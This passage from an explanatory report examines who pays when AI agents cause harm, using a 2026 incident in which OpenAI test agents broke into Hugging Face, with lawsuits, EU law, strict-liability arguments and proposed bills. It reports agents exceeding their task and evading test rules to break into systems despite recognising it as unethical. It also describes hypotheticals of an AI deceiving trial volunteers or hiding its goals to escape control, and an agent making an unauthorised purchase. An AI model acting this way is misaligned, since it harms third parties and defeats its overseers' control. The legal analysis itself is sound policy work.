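That question is central to the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion. On 29 September 2026, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that it broke the state's computer-crime statute. The statute covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer, or causes somebody to access it, without permission. The complaint argues that OpenAI's staff did so with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a related allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

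LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around the test's rules before resuming it on 7 July. But OpenAI says the leaders of its response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating. Knowing that agents had misused an internal service also does not amount to knowing that they would enter Hugging Face. The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as out of scope and unethical, but this helps LASST only if the court treats an agent's reasoning as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

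Another problem for LASST is that it does not own the computers that the agents entered. It is suing instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. As its loss, LASST cites dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. A ruling by the state's Supreme Court supports this argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the court held that staff time spent countering a business practice can count as a loss, as long as the organisation did not spend it on the lawsuit itself.

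LASST wants an injunction that would stop OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers, including through its agents. Even if LASST won completely, the judgment would not pay for Hugging Face's repairs. Private plaintiffs cannot obtain damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so the booking company would need another claim to get its money back. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, as saying that the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

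Public authorities have also begun cases. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law, and in September asked the court to block the development of models without independent oversight. The FTC can act against unfair practices that substantially injure consumers. But a victim cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the booking company would depend on the agency to take up the matter and obtain money for it.

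Most other lawsuits against AI developers concern what chatbots told their users. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios. One suit against the company alleges that ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Its claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Rulings in these cases could clarify what a developer owes to strangers and whether a model is a product. They are less likely to settle how much a company can recover for lost business, because most of the plaintiffs are individuals alleging injury or death.

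### Claims in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

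The booking company would get no compensation under the directive, even if it were based in the EU. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely financial losses. The developer could also defend itself by proving that it had never put the agent on the market or into service. By contrast, if an agent on sale to the public deleted a family's photographs from their home computer, the family could claim the cost of recovering them.

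A directive takes effect through national law, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt this one. If a state is late, a victim there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. Products put on the market before the new rules apply stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether it covered software. These include several of the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

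A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the booking company. It covered companies as well as individuals. The European Commission published it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

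Businesses in the EU therefore depend on national fault rules, which differ widely. Courts in the EU usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. French law has no general bar on recovering purely financial losses, so a Paris booking company that proved carelessness could seek the full $50 million. France also holds people strictly liable for damage done by things in their keeping, though lawyers dispute whether this covers software. Germany's main negligence provision protects property and certain other rights but not wealth in general, so a Berlin company would face much the same question about its overwritten files as one in California.

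### Dividing responsibility

In the example, the developer was running its own agent, so no customer shares the blame. When a business buys and deploys an agent, both the business's choices and the developer's affect what happens. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The table applies general negligence principles to four situations.

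| Situation | Who is most likely to pay | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from its developer's own test | The developer, if it was careless | The developer could not have foreseen the escape |
| A business gives an agent access it does not need, and the agent deletes a client's data | The business | The developer knew of the tendency and gave no warning |
| A user tells an agent to break into a company | The user | The developer could and should have prevented it |
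| An agent gets in with a password that the victim had left exposed | The developer, for part of the loss | A court blames the victim more, or not at all |

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor deliberately misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to use a power to stop the misuse when they should have. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce adds that the circumstances would have to be more extreme for a more general-purpose system. Ferguson argued similarly in 2024, when he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He did not think a developer should be penalised because other people might use a versatile tool to deceive. This reasoning gives little protection to a developer whose agent breaks into a system without anyone asking it to.

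The victim's own mistakes can reduce the damages. Suppose the booking company had left an administrator's password on a public website. If a court found the company 20% responsible for a recoverable loss of $50 million, the company would receive $40 million. The developer would have to prove the mistake and show that it contributed to the loss.

A developer and a deployer can both be at fault, for example if the developer sold an agent with a known weakness and the deployer ignored the warning. In California, each could then have to pay the victim's whole economic loss, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. Their contract may settle how they divide the loss, but it does not bind the booking company, which never signed it. The company can therefore recover its loss from whichever defendant has the money, as long as it can prove that defendant was at fault.

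## The case for strict liability

Under existing law, the booking company would usually have to prove that somebody at the developer was careless. Strict liability would remove that requirement, though the company would still have to show that the developer's agent broke in and how much the break-in cost. Axios describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute about AI agents.

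### What negligence leaves out

Supporters of strict liability doubt that care can make frontier AI safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares developing frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, which stay dangerous even with safeguards. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

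Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives a technical reason for the same doubt. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, and Anthropic itself had told California lawmakers that AI safety was "a nascent field". A developer could therefore follow current best practices and still release a model that helps somebody shut down a city's power grid. Weil thinks the responsible choice in such a case may be to wait until safeguards improve.

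The 2026 incidents give this argument mixed support. OpenAI estimated that ordinary care might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of its models' break-ins.

Another argument for strict liability is that victims may be unable to prove carelessness. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of petrol broke away from a truck in Washington State, and a 17-year-old motorist died in the fire. The state's Supreme Court imposed strict liability, partly because such a fire tends to destroy any evidence of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims of AI cannot prove carelessness either, because the developer holds the records of design, training and safety decisions. This claim is too strong for the United States, where courts can order a developer to hand the records over, but a small business may still be unable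 to afford the experts it needs to understand them. Strict liability would spare the business that cost, although it would still have to find out whose agent had broken in.

The third argument is about whether to build or release a system at all. Weil expects courts to examine a developer's tests and safeguards, but not its decision to train and deploy a system it did not understand. Weil compares this to a car accident. If a driver in a large SUV runs somebody over, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

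Suppose a developer runs a yearly programme of hacking tests. Even with every precaution a court would require, there is a 0.5% chance each year that an agent escapes and does $2 billion of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $10 million a year, and the programme is worth $6 million a year to the developer. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it takes those precautions, so it runs the programme even though the expected damage to others exceeds its own gain. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $4 million a year, so it would cancel the programme or look for a safer way to run it. If the programme were worth $30 million a year, the developer would run it under either rule.

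The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument for strict liability in 1980. If courts know which precautions are worthwhile, negligence and strict liability lead companies to take the same precautions, but only strict liability makes a company count the remaining harm when it decides how much to engage in an activity. Courts probably don't know which precautions are worthwhile in a field as new as AI. A strictly liable developer would also have a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of.

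The argument for strict liability is less convincing for safety tests. If a test reveals a danger that every developer then learns to avoid, the developer that ran it gets only part of the benefit but would pay for any accident the test caused, so strict liability could discourage the tests that society needs most. Weil concedes that companies would do too little safety research even if they paid for all the harm they caused, and suggests encouraging it with prizes and subsidies.

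### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if they classed frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability for such activities grew out of the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

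Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies strict liability to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that is not in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions. Driving kills far more people but fails the second condition because it is common, and most people who face its risks also benefit from driving or being driven.

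Many courts still use an older list of six factors, which also includes whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Under the commentary on that list, an activity can qualify for strict liability even though an accident is quite unlikely, if the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion.

Judges are cautious about extending strict liability to new activities. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a railway yard near Chicago, and the railway wanted the manufacturer that had shipped it to pay regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner declined to apply strict liability. The leak had probably happened because somebody failed to maintain or inspect the car, and negligence law could deal with that. Posner thought strict liability was useful mainly where care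 would not prevent accidents, because it then encourages people to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

### Whether frontier AI meets the test

The argument that the risk is highly significant depends on which harm a court considers. The reported incidents of 2026 physically injured nobody. But LEAP's median expert thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster was more likely than not by 2050, and some people who build these systems put the chance of human extinction above 10%. A plaintiff could quote a developer's executives on the danger. The developer could answer that METR rated the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-2026 models as low, and that the court should judge the model in the case rather than its possible successors.

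Posner's reasoning also helps the developer. A judge who read about the dismissed alerts and unused monitors in OpenAI's August review could conclude that negligence law was enough without strict liability. The plaintiff would need to show that the accident happened despite good precautions, or offer expert evidence that such accidents are bound to happen.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. The plaintiff would say the relevant activity is training and releasing those models, which is rarer than blasting. The developer could point out that the *Restatement*'s commentary treats power lines as common, although only a few companies run them, because the lines are everywhere in the community. The comparison to power lines is fairly good for a chatbot that millions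 of people use every day, but poor for an unreleased agent in a hacking test.

Courts have also mostly refused to treat making handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what other people do with the guns. The same reasoning would protect a developer whose customer misuses a model, but not one whose own agent escaped from a test.

A claim would therefore have a better chance if it described the activity narrowly, as running a highly capable hacking agent with its usual safeguards turned off, rather than as "developing AI", which includes much harmless work. Running such an agent is rare, and the danger comes from the activity itself. Even then, the developer could argue that properly isolating the agent from the internet would make the test safe.

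Passing the test would not guarantee the booking company compensation. The rule covers only physical harm, so the company would again have to persuade a court that its overwritten files counted as damaged property. The harm must also come from the risk that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The farmer could not recover under strict liability, because the rule applies to blasting due to the risk of flying rock and violent shaking, not frightened animals. A break-in is a much more typical danger of a hacking agent, so this limit should be less of an obstacle for the booking company.

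Weil thinks courts can and should treat building powerful systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous. Calo thinks they are unlikely to do so under current law, which seems more realistic, at least until an AI system causes serious physical harm despite careful precautions.

### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Supporters of strict liability recognise that it has a weakness. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a company that caused a million deaths would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them. A developer would therefore pay no more for a larger disaster than for one just large enough to bankrupt it.

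In a 2024 law paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, because there might be no court left to collect damages afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would make the developer pay for that harm and add punitive damages for the risk of the disaster.

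Weil gives the example of a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. They can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the company deployed a system willing to deceive and coerce people against its makers' wishes. Weil points out that a shrewder system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control, and he would make the company pay for taking that risk too.

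The size of the award follows from a simple condition: over time, the developer's expected punitive damages should equal the expected loss from the disasters nobody could collect on. Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the yearly chance of such a disaster, *L* its cost, and *p*<sub>s</sub> the yearly chance of a smaller accident that leads to an award. The punitive damages for each accident are then

*D* = (*p*<sub>d</sub> × *L*) / *p*<sub>s</sub>

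Suppose a developer's systems have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. Dividing $100 million by 1% gives punitive damages of $10 billion for each smaller accident. In most years the developer would owe nothing, but its expected bill would be $100 million a year, so any safeguard that removed the risk of disaster for less than that would be worth buying.

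This example has 1,000 payable accidents for every disaster. Weil shows that with this ratio of "warning shots" to disasters, punitive damages can cover disasters up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest award a developer could pay. With only ten warning shots per disaster, each award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, which probably no developer could pay. Weil accepts that governments may then need a different approach, such as approving AI systems before release as they do drugs.

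### Do small accidents track large ones?

The formula gives the right total only if the court uses figures for the developer being sued. If courts added $10 billion to every award, developers would have a reason to prevent small accidents even when doing so did not make a disaster less likely.

Suppose one developer introduces better backups, which make small accidents, the kind whose damages it could pay, ten times rarer but do nothing about the disaster. Another pays for research that makes the disaster ten times less likely but doesn't change the number of small accidents.

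| | Expected yearly loss from disaster | Expected yearly bill if every award is $10 billion | Award that would match the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Better backups | $100 million | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Research on the disaster | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

With a fixed award, the developer with backups saves $90 million a year without reducing the risk of the disaster, and the developer that paid for the research saves nothing. Courts could correct this by calculating a new award each time, but they would need to know how each safeguard changed the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil says this would require better methods and asks technical researchers to develop them. At present, experts could give a jury very different estimates. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's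 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 160 on the risk of catastrophe, and the same difference here would turn an award of $10 billion into one of about $60 million.

Some of the most dangerous systems might cause the fewest small accidents. A system that hides its goals until it can escape, as in Weil's example, would not manipulate any volunteers first. Its developer would pay nothing before the disaster, while the developer of a clumsier, less dangerous system would have to pay large awards. Punitive damages could still encourage precautions against both kinds of system where the same safeguards work on both. For example, isolating a test well stops both clumsy and cunning agents. But a monitor that catches only agents that openly describe their actions might prevent most small accidents without preventing any disasters.

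A court would also have to decide which accidents count as near misses. An agent deleting a customer's database because it misunderstood a command is weak evidence that AI will escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face is a much better candidate, because agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their task.

No court has considered such an award in that case, because Hugging Face has not sued and LASST can't obtain damages. If only half of all victims sued, each award in the example would have to double to $20 billion to have the same effect. An award that large would tempt more victims to sue, but it would also give one of them an enormous windfall. Indiana and Oregon already take most of any punitive award for the state, and other states could do the same.

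### Constitutional limits on the award

The US Constitution is probably a bigger obstacle to large punitive awards than the arithmetic. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court found $2 million in punitive damages excessive for a buyer who had received $4,000 in compensatory damages because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. It told courts to consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional.

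If the booking company recovered its $50 million, a $10 billion punitive award would be 200 times its compensation. A punitive award of nine times its compensation would be $450 million. If such an accident happened once every hundred years on average, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $4.5 million a year, less than a twentieth of the expected loss from the disaster.

In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a $10 trillion disaster would be outside the lawsuit. A jury may consider the danger to them in deciding how badly the developer behaved, but it can't charge the developer for their losses. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss,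 taking into account the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris*, the court said that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff.

California law adds a further obstacle, because it allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would rarely have acted in any of those ways, but Weil's argument still applies to it, because he wants it to pay for the risk that remains after those precautions.

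Legislators could remove the requirement of malice by statute. They could also replace punitive damages with a charge, calculated by a published method, that the developer pays to the state after a near miss. The developer would have fair warning of the cost, which was one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *BMW*, and no single victim would receive a fortune. Courts could still strike down the charge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Weil (2026) has continued to call for laws that make companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for what their systems do, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

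### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures that avoids the argument over the *Restatement*'s test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, simply declares the development, training and release of frontier models by large developers to be abnormally dangerous. The developers are strictly liable, but only for "catastrophic harm", which means at least one of the following:

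- 100 or more deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state; or
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries would count towards the limits whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. The ARCH Act would apply to companies that have done a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53, though each state could choose its own figure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This bar is broader than the one in California's AB 316, and it matters more because a plaintiff under the ARCH Act would not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

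If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each could be required to pay the victims' whole loss and then seek a share from the others. Suppose one developer trains a model, a second makes it better at hacking, and it then does $3 billion of damage to property. The victims could collect the full amount from whichever company had the money. The act would exempt the second company if it had never trained a frontier model itself, along with deployers, cloud companies and ordinary users. All of them would remain liable under other laws. The act would also void contracts that make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability under it, because the institute thinks developers use such contracts to shift the cost to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model.

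The rule for open weights, which anybody can download and modify, is harder to interpret. For five years, a developer that releases them would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version. But the act's general rule also covers these developers, and it has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. A court would have to decide whether the special rule replaces the general one. If it does, open releases would be treated somewhat more leniently than closed models, which the institute may not have intended. Critics of strict liability object to any such rule for open models because a developer cannot recall them.

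The thresholds create a sharp jump in liability. If a developer's models caused 99 deaths in a year, the families would need to prove fault or a defect under ordinary law. A hundredth death would make the developer strictly liable for all 100. Because of the thresholds, the act also applies mainly to disasters that a developer may be unable to pay for. It does not mention punitive damages. In 2024 Weil criticised Anthropic for proposing that developers should be liable only after a catastrophe, since nobody could enforce the largest judgments. The ARCH Act has the same problem, although it removes the need to prove fault, which Anthropic's proposal would have kept.

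For smaller harms, the institute wrote a companion bill on product liability. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2026), the bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective, and the bill would give courts a list of factors for deciding this, including the model's mechanisms for human control.

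### The CLAIM Act and its alternatives

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a more direct approach to AI agents in October 2026. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, she announced a discussion draft, circulated for comment, of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

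A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with the same incidents but keeps a fault test for developers. According to Stanciuc, they would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that liability could be criminal as well as civil, and could extend to the people who operate an agent as well as the company that developed it.

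A Rhode Island bill of 2025 proposed another kind of strict liability. It would have made developers liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if the model did something that would be a legal wrong for a human. Developers would have been liable even if they had been careful. This is close to the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, which does not now extend to software. One advantage is that courts already know how to judge human conduct. They could easily judge a model that broke into a company's servers, but would find it harder to say what a careful human would have done in a job that no human can do, such as checking a million transactions a minute.

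Most other state bills are less strict. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals in Illinois, New York and elsewhere to apply product liability to AI that is unreasonably dangerous, has a design flaw or lacks adequate warnings. Some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

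*AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), an earlier statement to the US Senate for the research group LawAI, recommended limiting strict liability to certain harms. It would cover harm from models that copy themselves out of a company's control, alter themselves, spread or pursue goals of their own, which are the behaviours that worry people most about loss of control. It would also cover attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law would require more precautions against harm that would be hard to contain or repair. That distinction matches the difference between a control incident and a loss of control quite well, but "self-directed" behaviour would be difficult to define in court. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, chose their own methods but were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them.

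### Which proposals reach the $50 million break-in

The table shows how the main rules would apply to the booking company's case if each bill had been in force in the relevant state when the agent broke in.

| Rule | What the booking company must show, besides the break-in and its cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity, under existing law | The test was uncommon and highly dangerous despite care, and the overwritten files count as physical harm | Probably fails |
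| ARCH Act | The harm disrupted critical infrastructure, or was part of more than $1 billion of property damage in 12 months | Fails |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | The agent was defective | Uncertain, because the agent was still in testing |
| CLAIM Act draft | Little else, since reasonable care is no defence | Probably succeeds |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer did not put reasonable limits on the agent's hacking | Succeeds if the evidence of carelessness is good |
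| Rhode Island's 2025 bill | The agent's conduct would be a wrong for a human | Probably succeeds |

The booking company's case falls far short of the ARCH Act's thresholds. A hotel website is not critical infrastructure. Passing the property damage threshold would take more than 20 such break-ins within a year if the company's whole $50 million loss counted, and more than 125 if only the $8 million repair bill did. The act would apply if the agent had shut down a regional power grid while breaking into the booking company, even if the repairs had cost much less than $50 million.

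The CLAIM draft and the Rhode Island bill fit the incidents of 2026 much better, because neither requires a huge loss or proof that the developer was careless. How much of the $50 million the booking company could recover would still depend on how the law defined harm. If the law covered only injury and property damage, the company could face the same argument over its $42 million in lost profits as it does under negligence. A legislature that wants the developer to pay for such a break-in would need to make lost income recoverable. It could limit that right to the company whose systems the agent entered, so that the hotels and others who lost business could not also sue.

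None of these rules would help much with passive loss of control. Weil acknowledges that liability works badly for harms that spread across society or follow from a long chain of causes. If institutions gradually handed their decisions to AI, no single victim could show which developer had caused the loss.

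## The case for fault-based and limited liability

Supporters of a fault rule agree that a careless developer should pay when its agent breaks into somebody else's servers. They object to making a careful developer pay too, which the CLAIM Act draft would do. Some would also protect developers from claims of carelessness if they publish certain documents or pass an outside audit.

### Careful companies and the benefits of AI

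The classic argument for negligence liability is in *The Common Law* (1881) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice. Holmes wrote that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". Courts are expensive and most activity benefits the public, so he thought the law should shift a loss to the defendant only for a good reason, such as failure to avoid a harm that a prudent person would have foreseen. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence usefully directs a court's attention to the people who build and manage an AI system. That focus would suit the Hugging Face case, in which staff had dismissed an alert and left monitors unused.

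Critics say strict liability penalises careful companies. Suppose a developer's agents would cause an expected $20 million of damage to strangers each year without safeguards, and $2 million with them. The safeguards cost $5 million a year. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost, including the safeguards.

| Rule | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | $5 million |
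| Strict liability | $20 million | $7 million |

The developer saves a lot by being careful under either rule. Under strict liability, the careful developer also pays for the $2 million of harm its agents still cause. Under negligence, the strangers bear that loss.

Sensible precautions will not prevent all harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against this kind of purchase, but it failed. If a court thought the safeguard was reasonable, the reporter would bear the loss under a negligence rule.

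A better argument for negligence is that developers receive only part of the benefit of what they build. Let *V* be what a project is worth to its developer, *E* what it is worth to everybody else, and *H* the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. The project is worthwhile for society if

*V* + *E* > *H*

A strictly liable developer goes ahead only if *V* is greater than *H*. The programme of hacking tests in the last section was worth $6 million a year to its developer and caused $10 million of expected damage, so strict liability would stop it. If the tests also saved other companies $20 million a year by revealing weaknesses, stopping them would be a mistake. Under negligence, the developer would run the tests whether or not they benefited anyone else.

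The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. If that average applied to the tests, they would be worth more than $250 million a year to other people. However, an average over half a century of inventions is weak evidence of the value of one hacking test. A government that wants more of a useful activity can also subsidise it, so that taxpayers who benefit from the tests pay for them, whereas a negligence rule in effect takes the subsidy from whichever company the agent attacks.

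Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a historical version of the argument in a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet services all developed with some protection from lawsuits. Software has had less formal protection. Its makers disclaim liability in contracts that customers cannot negotiate, courts have struggled to define careful programming, and most tort law deals with physical harm. Ball thinks software has driven American growth for at least two decades, and that tort liability could stop it from doing so.

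The examples support him less than they seem to. The United States set up a compensation fund for people injured by COVID vaccines, and it requires rocket companies to insure against harm to third parties. In both cases, the protection for companies came with another way to pay victims. The car and aircraft industries also became huge while manufacturers faced lawsuits.

### Contracts and strangers

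Ball opposes leaving the law as it is, which he considers the riskiest choice for AI companies. American law does not exempt software from tort, and judges could impose strict liability without legislation. He already sees signs of change, including a ruling that Snap could be liable for the design of a filter that displayed a user's speed and was linked to serious car crashes.

His most original suggestion is to replace most tort claims with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each use. A florist using an agent for routine orders might get generous cover from the developer, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. The contracts could include payments to bystanders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, AI companies would be protected from tort claims.

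A reader's comment under the Hyperdimensional essay identifies the main weakness, which is that injured third parties have no contract with the developer. They would agree to a low payment only if the law gave them nothing better without a contract, so a contract cannot settle what the law should give them. The developer can also usually prevent the harm more easily than a bystander can. In the hotel-booking company's case, there would be no customer contract to consult, because the developer was running the agent in its own test.

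Ball admits that his system would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. He also thinks liability of any kind gives companies only a weak reason to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to ignore extreme, unlikely costs. That is a reason not to rely on strict liability alone, but it doesn't favor negligence, which depends on the same managers.

### Small companies and open models

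Another objection is that strict liability favours the richest developers. A $50 million judgment would bankrupt a ten-person start-up but do little harm to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have to buy insurance for accidents they could not have prevented, and insurers might charge them more because they have no safety record.

But if the start-up is not liable, the victim has to bear the $50 million loss, and the victim may be a small business too. Negligence trials are also expensive, because both sides need experts to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done. Lawmakers can protect small developers more directly by exempting them from strict liability, as the ARCH Act would.

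Open models raise a harder problem because anyone can copy the published weights, remove the safety training and run the result in private. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but it can't do this for copies of a model it has published. Strict liability for any harm those copies cause could make publishing too risky for almost any company. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to policymakers asking them not to ban open models, which the companies said strengthen defences and increase transparency. Hugging Face's experience in July supports their argument, because its staff had to analyse the attack with an open model after commercial ones refused to help.

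The same article also gives opposing evidence. Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open models help defenders more than attackers.

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes a compromise. In a common-law case about AI, the court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control". This means having both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. The draft creates no defence and no presumption either way, so judges would still have to decide how these factors affect liability.

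The test works well for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI had the ability and the right to stop its agents, so it had material control of them. If a stranger alters a model's published weights and uses them for an attack, the company that published them has no such control. But the test measures control only at the time of the harm, and the company had complete control when it decided to publish. Under a negligence rule, a court can examine that decision by considering what the company knew about the model's abilities and how easily others could remove its safeguards. For most open models, this seems a better rule than strict liability, which would treat a harmless translation model and an expert hacking model alike if each contributed to an attack.

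A related objection is that strict liability puts the cost on a developer that does not control how customers use its product. If a bank gives an agent far more access than it needs, the bank is in the best position to prevent the damage. Victims can also be careless. Strict liability can account for both by letting the developer recover part of the damages from the bank and by reducing the damages when the victim was at fault. The objection is weak when the developer itself was running the agent.

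### Standards, juries and safe harbours

Few jurors could say how a careful company isolates a hacking test, though they know what a careful driver does. Two juries might reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards, and a developer would learn only after an accident which precautions the law required. This complaint is fair, but it applies mainly to negligence, because under strict liability the jury would not have to judge the developer's care.

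People who want to keep a fault rule therefore often propose a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. In one of Ball's compromises, companies or a standards body would write down best practices for security and reducing risk, and companies that followed them would have effective protection from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the list and rely on its insurance. Haykel calls such immunity a "carrot" that can encourage companies to be open about their practices and accept audits that prevent harm.

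In 2025, California considered Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The original bill would have given developers of certified models a defence to lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent certification, backed the bill, but it stalled in committee that year.

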